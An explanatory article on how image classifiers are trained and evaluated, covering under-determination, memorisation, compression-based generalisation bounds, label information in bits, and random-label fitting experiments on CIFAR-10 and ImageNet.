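# Generalisation and Memorisation in Large Image Classifiers Trained on Limited Labelled Data

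## How an image classifier is trained and judged

An image classifier is a program that takes in a digital picture and returns the name of what it shows, picked from a fixed list such as "frog", "truck" and "ship". Engineers supply labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and a large one often has more adjustable numbers than training images. Many settings of those numbers then reproduce the labels equally well but give different answers for other pictures. This is called under-determination (some papers write "underspecification"), and it means that the labelled images alone do not determine how a trained network classifies a new picture.

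### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The network is a function f(x; w) that turns this list x into one score per class, where w is the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. The class with the highest score is the answer. Once the weights are set, the function gives an answer for every possible image, including images unlike any in the training set.

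*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an early image classifier, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. The perceptron multiplied each pixel value by a weight and added up the results. It assigned the image to one class if the sum was positive and to the other if it was not. Whenever it misclassified a training image, it adjusted the weights slightly. A modern network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers (often just replacing negative values with zero).

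A convolutional network restricts the sums to suit images. Each filter covers a small patch, perhaps three pixels by three, and slides across the image with the same weights at every position. An edge or a spot of colour therefore produces the same response wherever it lies. A fully connected network lacks this restriction, so it has to learn from examples that a frog in the left corner and a frog in the right corner belong to the same class. Transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others.

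Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and this is the loss. The usual choice first converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class received. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. As Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, set it out, training then amounts to a search for the weights that make the total loss over all n training images as small as possible:

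minimise over w: Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Here yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ. To minimise the objective, stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of training images, computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a short step that way, and repeats with another batch, usually over many passes through the data. Hardt and Recht point out that the perceptron's correction rule is an instance of this method. The objective depends only on the training data.

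Engineers commonly use data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images at each pass, by cropping them or changing their brightness, while keeping the labels. This adds knowledge that the original labels lack, because whoever chooses the alterations is asserting that a slightly cropped truck is still a truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the web page for a standard data set, reports that an early convolutional network mislabelled 18 percent of new images without augmentation and 11 percent with it.

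### The images and their labels

Much of the research on these questions uses three collections. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of the 32-by-32 pictures described above. ImageNet, in the version used for a yearly competition from 2012, has larger photographs and much finer classes, including 120 breeds of dog.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Images for evaluation |
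|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | 50,000 (validation set) |

Images are easy to collect, since a search engine will return them by the million, but labelling them takes human attention. Both CIFAR sets come from a collection of 80 million small web images, and CIFAR-10's 60,000 images are fewer than one in a thousand of these. The search terms used to find the 80 million images could serve as rough labels, but Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, judged them too full of errors for testing algorithms because nobody had checked them by hand.

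ImageNet's organisers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check candidate images. Workers saw the images together with the definition of a class and marked those that contained the object. Because one opinion was rarely enough, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on a first sample from each class to determine how much agreement that class required. A Burmese cat required about five people, and a cat of any kind required fewer. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves, they found five errors.

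That figure makes the labels look somewhat better than they are. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, note that the workers only confirmed whether the named object was present and saw no alternative names. A picture of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse can pass this check under any of several labels, and they estimate that 15 to 21 percent of the validation images show objects from more than one class. Some labels are plainly wrong. A separate vision model classified nearly a quarter of the training images labelled "tiger cat", meaning a striped house cat, as "tiger", and Kisel and colleagues accept this as an estimate of the share that show tigers. A network that interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, has also fitted these errors.

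### Held-out, shifted and adversarial images

A lookup table could label every training image correctly, so a perfect score on those images is little evidence that a network can classify new ones. Researchers therefore set some labelled images aside before training and test the finished network on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen images from the same source that the network classifies correctly. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy.

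A modest number of held-out images is enough to estimate a classifier's true error rate. This follows from a standard inequality, which Hardt and Recht apply to a function fixed before anyone looks at the sample. If the n test images are independent draws from the source, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the chance of underestimating the error rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points is therefore below 5 percent, however many weights the network has. The same reasoning does not apply to the training images, because training fits the function to them.

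The assumption that images are sampled independently holds only approximately. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images in ImageNet's validation set show the same building in Buenos Aires. The validation images labelled "canoe" show only kayaks, although the training images with that label mostly show canoes.

High held-out accuracy also does not guarantee high accuracy on images from other sources. A stress test measures accuracy on images that differ from the training source in some chosen way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran many such tests on 55 ImageNet models. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 75.9 percent of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy was 63.3 percent on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that they still count as coming from the same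 source, so being from the same source is evidently a matter of degree. Its accuracy fell to 17.9 percent on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that networks trained on ImageNet labels typically lose more than half their accuracy, averaged over five shifted image sets.

The remaining test uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them while people see no relevant change. Researchers define "slightly" by setting a maximum size ε for the change, or perturbation, so the altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image.

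Under the most common measure of size, ε limits how much any single pixel value may change. On a scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most eight steps. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same method as training, but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly when each may be attacked in this way within the bound. The bound is convenient, but it excludes some changes that make no difference to a viewer. For example, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can change individual pixel values by much more than eight steps.

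Robust accuracy remains well below ordinary accuracy even in networks built to withstand attack. Such networks are mostly produced by adversarial training, in which the network trains on worst-case perturbed images with their original labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 with the best undefended one, which reaches 99.50 percent on clean test images. The most robust of the 98 scored 93.6 percent on clean images and 75.28 percent under attack with a perturbation bound of 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading robust classifiers on ImageNet. The strongest scored 79.7 percent on clean images and 62.3 percent under attack with a tighter bound of 4/255.

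Two trained networks can score almost the same on held-out images and still perform differently on other kinds of images. In measurements by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary ViT-B, a transformer, score 75.9 and 75.8 percent on the ImageNet validation set. The ResNet does better on ObjectNet, with 17.9 percent against 13.2, but the transformer does better on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, with a score of 34.3 against 23.3. Someone who saw only the validation results would have no reason to prefer either network and could not predict which would do better on each kind of picture.

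### Two meanings of "memorise"

Researchers use the word "memorisation" in several ways, two of which matter here. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, criticise the inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions in the literature, and the use of the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting".

If labels carry no pattern, for example because they are random, a network can get them right only by storing, in some form, which label goes with which image. Large classifiers can do this, which makes random labels a useful test of capacity, meaning what a network is able to fit.

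The other concerns a single training image, usually in a data set with sensible labels. Label memorisation, a measure due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, is the rise in the chance that a model labels a training image correctly when that image is included in training:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on image i, trained with it) − Pr(correct on image i, trained without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. If 98 of 100 networks trained with an unusual photograph of a truck label it correctly, but only 30 of 100 trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.68. Most of the success on that photograph then depends on including it in the training set. A typical photograph of a truck might score close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other trucks.

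The two meanings of memorisation agree for a random label. On CIFAR-10, a network that never saw the image would guess its random label one time in ten, so a perfect fit gives a score of about 0.9. The meanings differ for a rare but correctly labelled image, which may be the only example of a real pattern.

Overfitting, the point in training or in model size at which performance on new images gets worse, differs from both meanings. Hardt and Recht do prove a mathematical link: the expected generalisation gap equals the average effect that including an example in the training set has on the loss for that example. But a gap is only a difference between two accuracies, and it can be wide while held-out accuracy is still rising. Usynin and colleagues reject older definitions that equated memorisation with the gap, citing evidence that memorising particular examples can improve accuracy on new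 ones.

### More weights than images

Classical statisticians warned against models with more adjustable numbers than data points. A curve with ten free coefficients can pass exactly through any ten measurements, noise included, and may then swing wildly between them. Textbooks plotted error on new data against model size as a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, the error first falls because the model can express more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. The remedy was a smaller model or regularisation, which adds pressure towards simple solutions. The standard example of regularisation is weight decay, which penalises large weights.

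A large image classifier can fit every training label and still classify most new images correctly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. It had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image, and was therefore overparameterised, meaning it had enough weights to fit its labels in many different ways. It fitted all 50,000 training labels without a mistake. Without weight decay or augmentation, it still labelled 85.75 percent of the test images correctly, and random cropping alone raised that to 89.31 percent.

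Hardt and Recht describe two patterns that occur in practice instead of the U-shaped curve. Sometimes the error on new data rises as the model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training label, then falls again as the model grows further. This is called double descent. In many other cases, the error keeps falling as the model grows. They see no evidence that heavily overparameterised models, as a class, fail to generalise.

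Large networks that fit their training labels exactly can still differ widely in accuracy on new images. Zhang and colleagues trained two other networks on the same 50,000 images, again without augmentation or weight decay, and both reached 100 percent on the training labels. AlexNet, an older convolutional design, got 76.07 percent of the test images right, while a fully connected network with three layers of 512 units got 52.39 percent. These two and the earlier network all had between 1.3 and 1.8 million weights. Their fit to the training labels cannot explain why their test accuracy differed by as much as 33 points.

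## How much a labelled data set constrains a network

Networks that fit CIFAR-10's training labels equally well can differ widely on new images, so the labels leave much of a network's behaviour on new images undetermined. One way to estimate how much is to compare the amount of information in the labels with the number of weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this comparison for the original AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. They estimated that each ImageNet label imposes 10 bits of constraint, too few to learn so many weights "without considerable overfitting". They wrote that the recognition task "cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet", so a model also needs a lot of prior knowledge.

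### Ten bits per label

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one class out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂(1000), or 9.97, bits. For ImageNet's whole training set the sum is

1,281,167 × log₂(1000) ≈ 12.8 million bits,

which is about a fifth of a bit for each of AlexNet's weights. CIFAR-10 has fewer images and only ten classes, so its labels hold 50,000 × log₂(10), or about 166,000, bits. The small Inception network that fitted them all had 1.65 million weights. That makes a tenth of a bit per weight.

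Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits. At that precision, AlexNet's weights have 2 to the power of 1.92 billion possible settings, while the training images have 2 to the power of 12.8 million possible labellings. Every setting produces exactly one labelling, so an average of about 2 to the power of 1.91 billion settings produce each labelling. The labels would need to contain about 150 times as much information to single out one setting.

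### Why counting weights exaggerates the gap

The labels cannot determine the weights, as the argument claims, but only the function from images to labels matters, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if a unit replaces negative values with zero, doubling every weight leading into it and halving every weight leading out leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

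Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, prove a more striking version for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing between layers. They construct a training schedule that makes the weights arbitrarily large while the network computes the same function at every step as it would under ordinary training.

Exact symmetries like these remove only a small part of AlexNet's surplus. Reordering a layer of 4,096 units accounts for about 43,000 bits out of 1.92 billion. Weights that hardly matter account for more of the surplus. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) reports that deleting half the weights of a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 left its training accuracy essentially unchanged. The 60 million weights are not independent choices, so counting them as if they were understates how much the labels constrain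 the network.

Data augmentation multiplies the number of training images but does not remove the shortage of label bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues cut patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and also used their mirror images. By their count, this enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 (32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical ones and two reflections). Multiplying the label bits by 2,048 would give 26 billion bits, over 400 for each weight, but would overstate the constraint because the copies are, in their words, "highly interdependent". Neighbouring patches share nearly all their pixels and always carry the same label.

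A constraint that takes only a few lines of code to write can still rule out a great many functions. Data augmentation, for example, adds the rule that patches and mirror images of a training image keep its label. This constrains the function at 2,048 points around every training image. Without it, AlexNet overfitted so much that its designers would have had to use a much smaller network.

### A three-pixel example

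The difference between fitting the labels and fixing the function is easiest to see in a linear model, where one can work everything out. Suppose an image has three pixels and the model's output is a weighted sum of them, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. There are two training images:

- (1, 0, 0) with label +1
- (0, 1, 0) with label −1

The first image forces w₁ = 1 and the other forces w₂ = −1. Neither has anything in the third pixel, so w₃ can take any value c. Every weight vector (1, −1, c) fits both labels exactly, and its output for a new image (x₁, x₂, x₃) is

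x₁ − x₂ + c·x₃.

All the models that fit the data give the same output for an image whose third pixel is zero, because c drops out. For example, they all output 1 for the image (2, 1, 0). If the third pixel is not zero, the output depends on c, which the data do not determine. For the image (1, 0, 1), the output is 1 + c, which is 1 if c = 0 and −2 if c = −3. Training still produces a model with a particular value of c, and a later section discusses which one.

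Suppose there are d weights and n training images, with n smaller than d, and that the images are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The weight vectors that fit all the labels then form a flat set with d − n dimensions. If a new image is a weighted sum of the training images, every fitting model outputs the same weighted sum of their labels. For any other image and any chosen output, some fitting model produces that output. If some training images are weighted sums of others, n should count only the independent ones.

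This explains why some altered copies help and others do not. A brighter copy (2, 0, 0) with the label +2 is a multiple of an image already in the set, so it leaves c free. Adding a copy (1, 0, 1) with the label +1 assumes that the third pixel does not affect the label. It requires 1 + c = 1, so this one copy is enough to fix c at 0.

Class labels constrain the weights less than this, because the output only needs to have the right sign. The weight w₁ can then be any positive number and w₂ any negative number, so the image (1, 1, 0), whose output previously had to be 0, can be assigned to either class.

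The rule does not apply directly to a deep network because the network is not linear in its weights. It does apply to the last layer if the earlier layers are held fixed, because the last layer computes weighted sums of the features they produce. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features and ImageNet has over a million training images, so the last layer alone has little freedom. Most of the freedom must lie in the layers that compute the features.

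Functions that are nearly useless on new images can still fit the labels of an ordinary data set, and a network can learn such a function if something in training pushes it towards one. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty to the loss whenever two images of the same digit produced similar features. The penalty did not restrict the networks' answers. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, while accuracy on new images fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing.

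### Description length

It is fairer to compare the label bits with the length of the shortest description of the trained network. A description can omit anything that does not affect the network's function, which largely avoids the exaggeration that comes from counting weights.

If a sender and a receiver both have CIFAR-10's training images but only the sender has the labels, sending the labels one by one takes 166,000 bits, or 20.3 kilobytes. The sender could instead transmit a compressed network and corrections to its predictions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) reduced the total to 8.6 kilobytes this way in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Luck cannot explain the saving, because there are so few short descriptions that any one scheme could shrink fewer than one in 2 to the power of 95,000 of all possible labellings that much. The labels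 follow from the images by a rule that a fairly short program can capture, and well over half of the 166,000 bits are redundant.

The length of a description depends on what sender and receiver agree on beforehand, which can include prior knowledge about the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 weights each. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network had the shorter description. When they shuffled the pixels of the images, which destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels, the convolutional network became harder to compress and lost this advantage. A design that suits the data therefore saves bits that the labels would otherwise have to supply.

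Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, but any actual compression gives an upper limit on its length. That limit is enough to prove something about how the network performs on new images.

### What compression bounds guarantee

The proof extends the inequality for held-out images, in which exp(−2nε²) limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more, to functions that training has picked. Suppose that one fixes a code in advance, in which the function h has a description of L(h) bits and no description is the beginning of another. One can then divide up a total permitted risk of failure δ and give each function the share δ·2^(−L(h)). These shares add up to no more than δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives

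true error ≤ training error + √[(L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

for all describable functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of weights appears nowhere. A network with a billion weights gets a good guarantee if it fits the training labels and its description is short relative to the number of images.

Zhou and colleagues used a refined version of this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet. They trained a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, then deleted two thirds of its weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values. This shrank the network from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes. Small random changes to the weights hardly affected its predictions, so some of the information in their exact values was unnecessary. Deducting it left 350 kilobytes, compared with about 1,560 kilobytes for ImageNet's labels.

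The pruned network's error rate was guaranteed, at 95 percent confidence, to be below 96.5 percent. Its measured error was around 40 percent, and random guessing gives 99.9 percent. They used a sharper inequality because the simple formula above gives a bound of 123 percent. AlexNet itself was too large for their method. They estimated that a network with 90 percent training accuracy and an effective size of about 30 kilobytes would get a sharp guarantee, which is consistent with the 36 percent bound from the simple formula.

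Lotfi and colleagues compressed their networks much more. They let the weights change from their random starting values only along a few thousand random directions. The receiver can regenerate both the starting values and the directions from a short seed, so the sender transmits only how far to go along each direction. For CIFAR-10, 3,500 directions with seven possible step values gave the best guarantee. The network took up 1.2 kilobytes and had a guaranteed error of 58.2 percent. For ImageNet, the network took up 46.3 kilobytes and had a guaranteed error of 93.5 percent.

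Those figures are far from what the same kinds of network achieve in practice, and Zhang and Louis doubt that they explain much. Heavy rounding damages the network, so it makes many mistakes even on its training images, whereas an uncompressed network makes practically none. Zhang and Louis found that this training error accounts for most of the bound, and the simple formula supports this, since 1.2 kilobytes contributes about 26 of the 58.2 points, leaving about 32 for training mistakes. They also found that the description length barely changed as the number of training images grew, although a network trained on more images has presumably learned more. The guarantee remains valid, but it applies to the damaged network rather than the one people use.

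Splitting the training data in two can give a much lower error bound. Lotfi and colleagues also trained a network on half of ImageNet, treated the result as known to both sides, and applied the bound to the other half, which lowered the guarantee to 40.9 percent. They point out that almost all the learning then happens before the description starts, and that the bound amounts to a test on held-out images. It confirms that the network works but doesn't explain why.

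*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures description length without compressing the weights, to try to avoid the damage that compression does. A sender and a receiver share the images, the architecture, the starting weights and the training program. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same network on the labels sent so far. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, so labels that the network predicts well take few bits. At the end, the receiver can rebuild the trained network without having been sent any weights. The measure of complexity is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the labels with the final network. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, this difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a condition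 that they cannot check directly.

Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.25 or less for an earlier measure of the information in the weights. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because the network predicts each block before it trains on it, so the total loss reflects its performance on unseen images.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) compress a stand-in instead of the real network. If the real network mislabels an image, either the stand-in mislabels it too or the two disagree. The real network's error is therefore at most the stand-in's error plus the rate of disagreement, and measuring disagreement requires only unlabelled images. Göring and colleagues do not use description length. They train a network on four fifths of the data and label each remaining image by a vote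 among the training images with the most similar features. They then add the vote's error, its disagreement with this network, and the disagreement between this network and one trained on all the data.

The table gives the guaranteed limits on the error rate, in percent, for networks trained from scratch on each data set.

| Source | Network that the guarantee covers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
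|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, for comparison | none | 90 | 99 | 99.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed, with noise in the weights | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | 58.2 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-18 | 17.4 | – | – |
| Göring and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 44.6 | – |

The ResNet-50 in the last row mislabelled 4.3 percent of CIFAR-10's test images. Applying the ordinary held-out inequality to that figure gives a guarantee of about 5.5 percent, with far less work than the method of Göring and colleagues. Their method is useful for locating where errors come from, but it relies on held-out labels to certify what the network has learned. It is therefore weaker evidence of how far labels constrain a network than the bound of Lotfi and colleagues, even though that bound is much looser.

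All these guarantees concern the average error on images from the same source as the training set. In the three-pixel example, if the source only produces images whose third pixel is zero, the models with c = 0 and c = −3 have the same error rate, so no such bound can distinguish them. A model with a short description and a low guaranteed error can behave in almost any way on images that the source never produces.

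### Class labels and richer supervision

If ten bits per image are too few, an obvious remedy is to collect more label information. Krizhevsky and colleagues tried this in 2012 with the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Each label there carries 14.4 bits, for a total of about 216 million, 17 times the competition's total. Most of the increase comes from the additional images, since the finer categories add less than 50 percent to the bits in each label. They trained a network on the full collection and then continued training it on the competition's 1,000 classes. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 16.6 percent of images, compared with 18.2 percent for a network trained only on the competition data. The new network also had an extra layer, so the additional labels may not account for all of the improvement. Averaging the predictions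 of five networks trained on the competition data alone did slightly better, at 16.4 percent.

Captions can carry more information than category names. Ten words, each drawn from 10,000 equally likely ones, would hold 133 bits, although real captions are much more predictable than that. How much of this information reaches the network depends on the training task, which is often to match each image with its own caption from a batch. Picking one caption out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, about as much as an ImageNet label provides. But the wrong captions change from batch to batch, so the network cannot rely on one fixed set of distinctions. A caption that mentions a wet street or a second dog can lead the network to learn features that no class label would.

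Self-supervised training takes its targets from the images themselves instead of from human labels, for instance by requiring similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. A raw image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, about 120,000 times as much as its label. Most of those bits record details unrelated to the class, such as the exact texture of the grass, so the ratio is a poor measure of the signal's value. Krizhevsky and colleagues left out such training to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

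Göring and colleagues took DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels, froze the weights and classified each new image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features. On ImageNet they used only about 40 labelled images per class, whose labels contain roughly 400,000 bits, or 3 percent of the information in the full set of training labels. The version with 304 million weights mislabelled 20.9 percent of the remaining images, against a guaranteed upper limit of 23.1 percent. On CIFAR-10 it mislabelled 0.9 percent, against a limit of 1.4 percent. These limits apply only to the vote and take the features as given, so they do not explain how the network learned such good features.

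DINOv2's advantage over label-trained features varies with the task. Under the same procedure, ViT-L/16, a transformer classifier of the same size, did nearly as well on ImageNet, with an error rate of 21.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 29.5 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for DINOv2. Plausibly, training on class labels keeps only the distinctions those classes need, while training on the images themselves keeps more. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the networks also differ in their training images and methods. Size alone does not seem to explain the advantage, since a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion weights had an error rate of 21.2 percent on ImageNet, marginally worse than the one with 304 million.

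## Training on random labels and random pixels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels to find out how much an ordinary classifier can fit. They borrowed the design from randomisation tests in statistics, which run the same procedure on the real data and on a scrambled copy. Random labels, unlike the true ones, follow no rule that a network could learn, so it has to store them. The researchers were surprised that training on the random labels still succeeded and did not slow down substantially.

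### Six versions of CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of the data:

- the original images with their true labels
- partially corrupted labels, where each label has a probability p of giving way to a randomly chosen class
- random labels throughout
- shuffled pixels, with one random rearrangement of the pixels for all training and test images
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for every image
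- Gaussian noise with the same average and spread as the real images

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way preserves the connection between images and labels but separates neighbouring pixels. Shuffling each image differently preserves at most its overall mix of colours, and replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise removes even that. When labels were randomised, each image kept the same random label throughout training.

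The training settings were the same throughout. The small Inception network started with a step size of 0.1 and the other networks with 0.01, and the step size shrank by 5 percent after each pass through the training data. Training used no weight decay or data augmentation. All five networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, and the table gives their other results in percent.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
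|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without normalisation layers | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one layer of 512 units | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The small Inception network also fitted the random pixels and the Gaussian noise, and it started to fit them sooner than it did randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to fit with arbitrary labels because they lie further apart than photographs of the same class.

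The networks also fitted the partially corrupted labels perfectly, whatever share of them was wrong. Test error rose steadily with that share until it reached the 90 percent expected from guessing. At intermediate levels of corruption, the networks therefore learned what remained of the relationship between images and labels and also memorised the wrong labels.

On ImageNet, a harder test, Inception v3, the full-size version of the network, fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11 percent. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so would probably bring the fit to 100 percent.

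### Regularisers on and off

To test whether regularisation normally prevents this kind of fitting, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with various combinations of the three methods it ordinarily uses: augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Accuracies are in percent, and a dash means they report no run.

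| Regularisers in use | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | – |
| Augmentation only | 92.33 | 72.95 | – |
| Dropout and weight decay | – | – | 91.18 |
| Weight decay only | 90.60 | 67.18 | 87.81 |
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 |

Trained on the true labels without any regulariser, the network still labelled 59.80 percent of new images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. It also fitted 91.18 percent of the random labels despite dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new images.

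Regularisation made a large difference to test accuracy. Without any regularisation, test error rose from 22 to 40 percent and the generalisation gap widened from 14 to 40 points. Augmentation, which adds information about images, recovered 13 of the 18 lost points of test accuracy by itself.

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the larger fully connected network still fitted all the random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception fitted 99.93 percent of the random labels with random cropping and 99.28 percent with random flips and rotations, though these two runs needed more passes through the data and a changed decay setting.

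### How much the ImageNet network stored

A network that fits random labels must contain information about them, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that something is impossible. Suppose that a label is one of K equally likely classes and that the network gets it wrong with probability e. The network then holds at least

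log₂K − H(e) − e·log₂(K − 1) bits

about that label, where H(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). The formula starts from the full information in the label and subtracts whatever someone who knows the network's answer would still have to find out. That person needs to know whether the answer is right, which takes H(e) bits on average, and if it is wrong, which of the other K − 1 classes is correct.

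For Inception v3, K is 1,000 and e is 0.048. The label has 9.97 bits, the two deductions are 0.28 and 0.48 bits, and about 9.2 bits remain. The random labels are independent of each other, so the amounts add up:

1,281,167 × 9.21 ≈ 11.8 million bits, or about 1,440 kilobytes.

The images cannot supply any of this, because the labels have nothing to do with them. It must all be in the weights.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives the network's size as less than 25 million weights. All of ImageNet's labels together contain 12.8 million bits, so each weight stored about half a bit on average. This is a minimum for what the network stored and may be far below what it could store, since the labels contained no more bits to memorise.

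Measurements on other networks suggest that Inception v3 had more than enough capacity to store the random labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on random labels stored up to about 0.78 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight for language models. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of convolutional networks, assumes that a network's capacity in bits is about equal to its number of weights. Even at the lowest of these rates, 25 million weights could hold 19.6 million bits. If convolutional networks are roughly similar, Inception v3 probably missed the last 5 percent of the labels because of how it was trained, not because it lacked capacity.

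The random-label network differs from one trained on true labels in its description length, even if both have the same number of weights. No code fixed in advance could be expected to compress the random-label network below 1,440 kilobytes (11.8 million bits) without losing some of the labels. Zhou and colleagues compressed a network trained on ImageNet's true labels to an effective size of 350 kilobytes, although it was a smaller network and made more training errors. For a description of 11.8 million bits, the simple compression bound adds 179 percentage points to the training error, so it correctly gives no guarantee for a network that does no better than chance on new images.

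### A small network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any n distinct images with d pixel values each, and any n target numbers, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights outputs exactly the right number for every image. The network has n units of the kind that replaces negative values with zero, often called ReLU units, and computes

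c(x) = Σ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), for j = 1 to n.

All the units share the d weights in a, which turn an image x into a single number, a·x. Each unit also has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, which make up the other 2n parameters.

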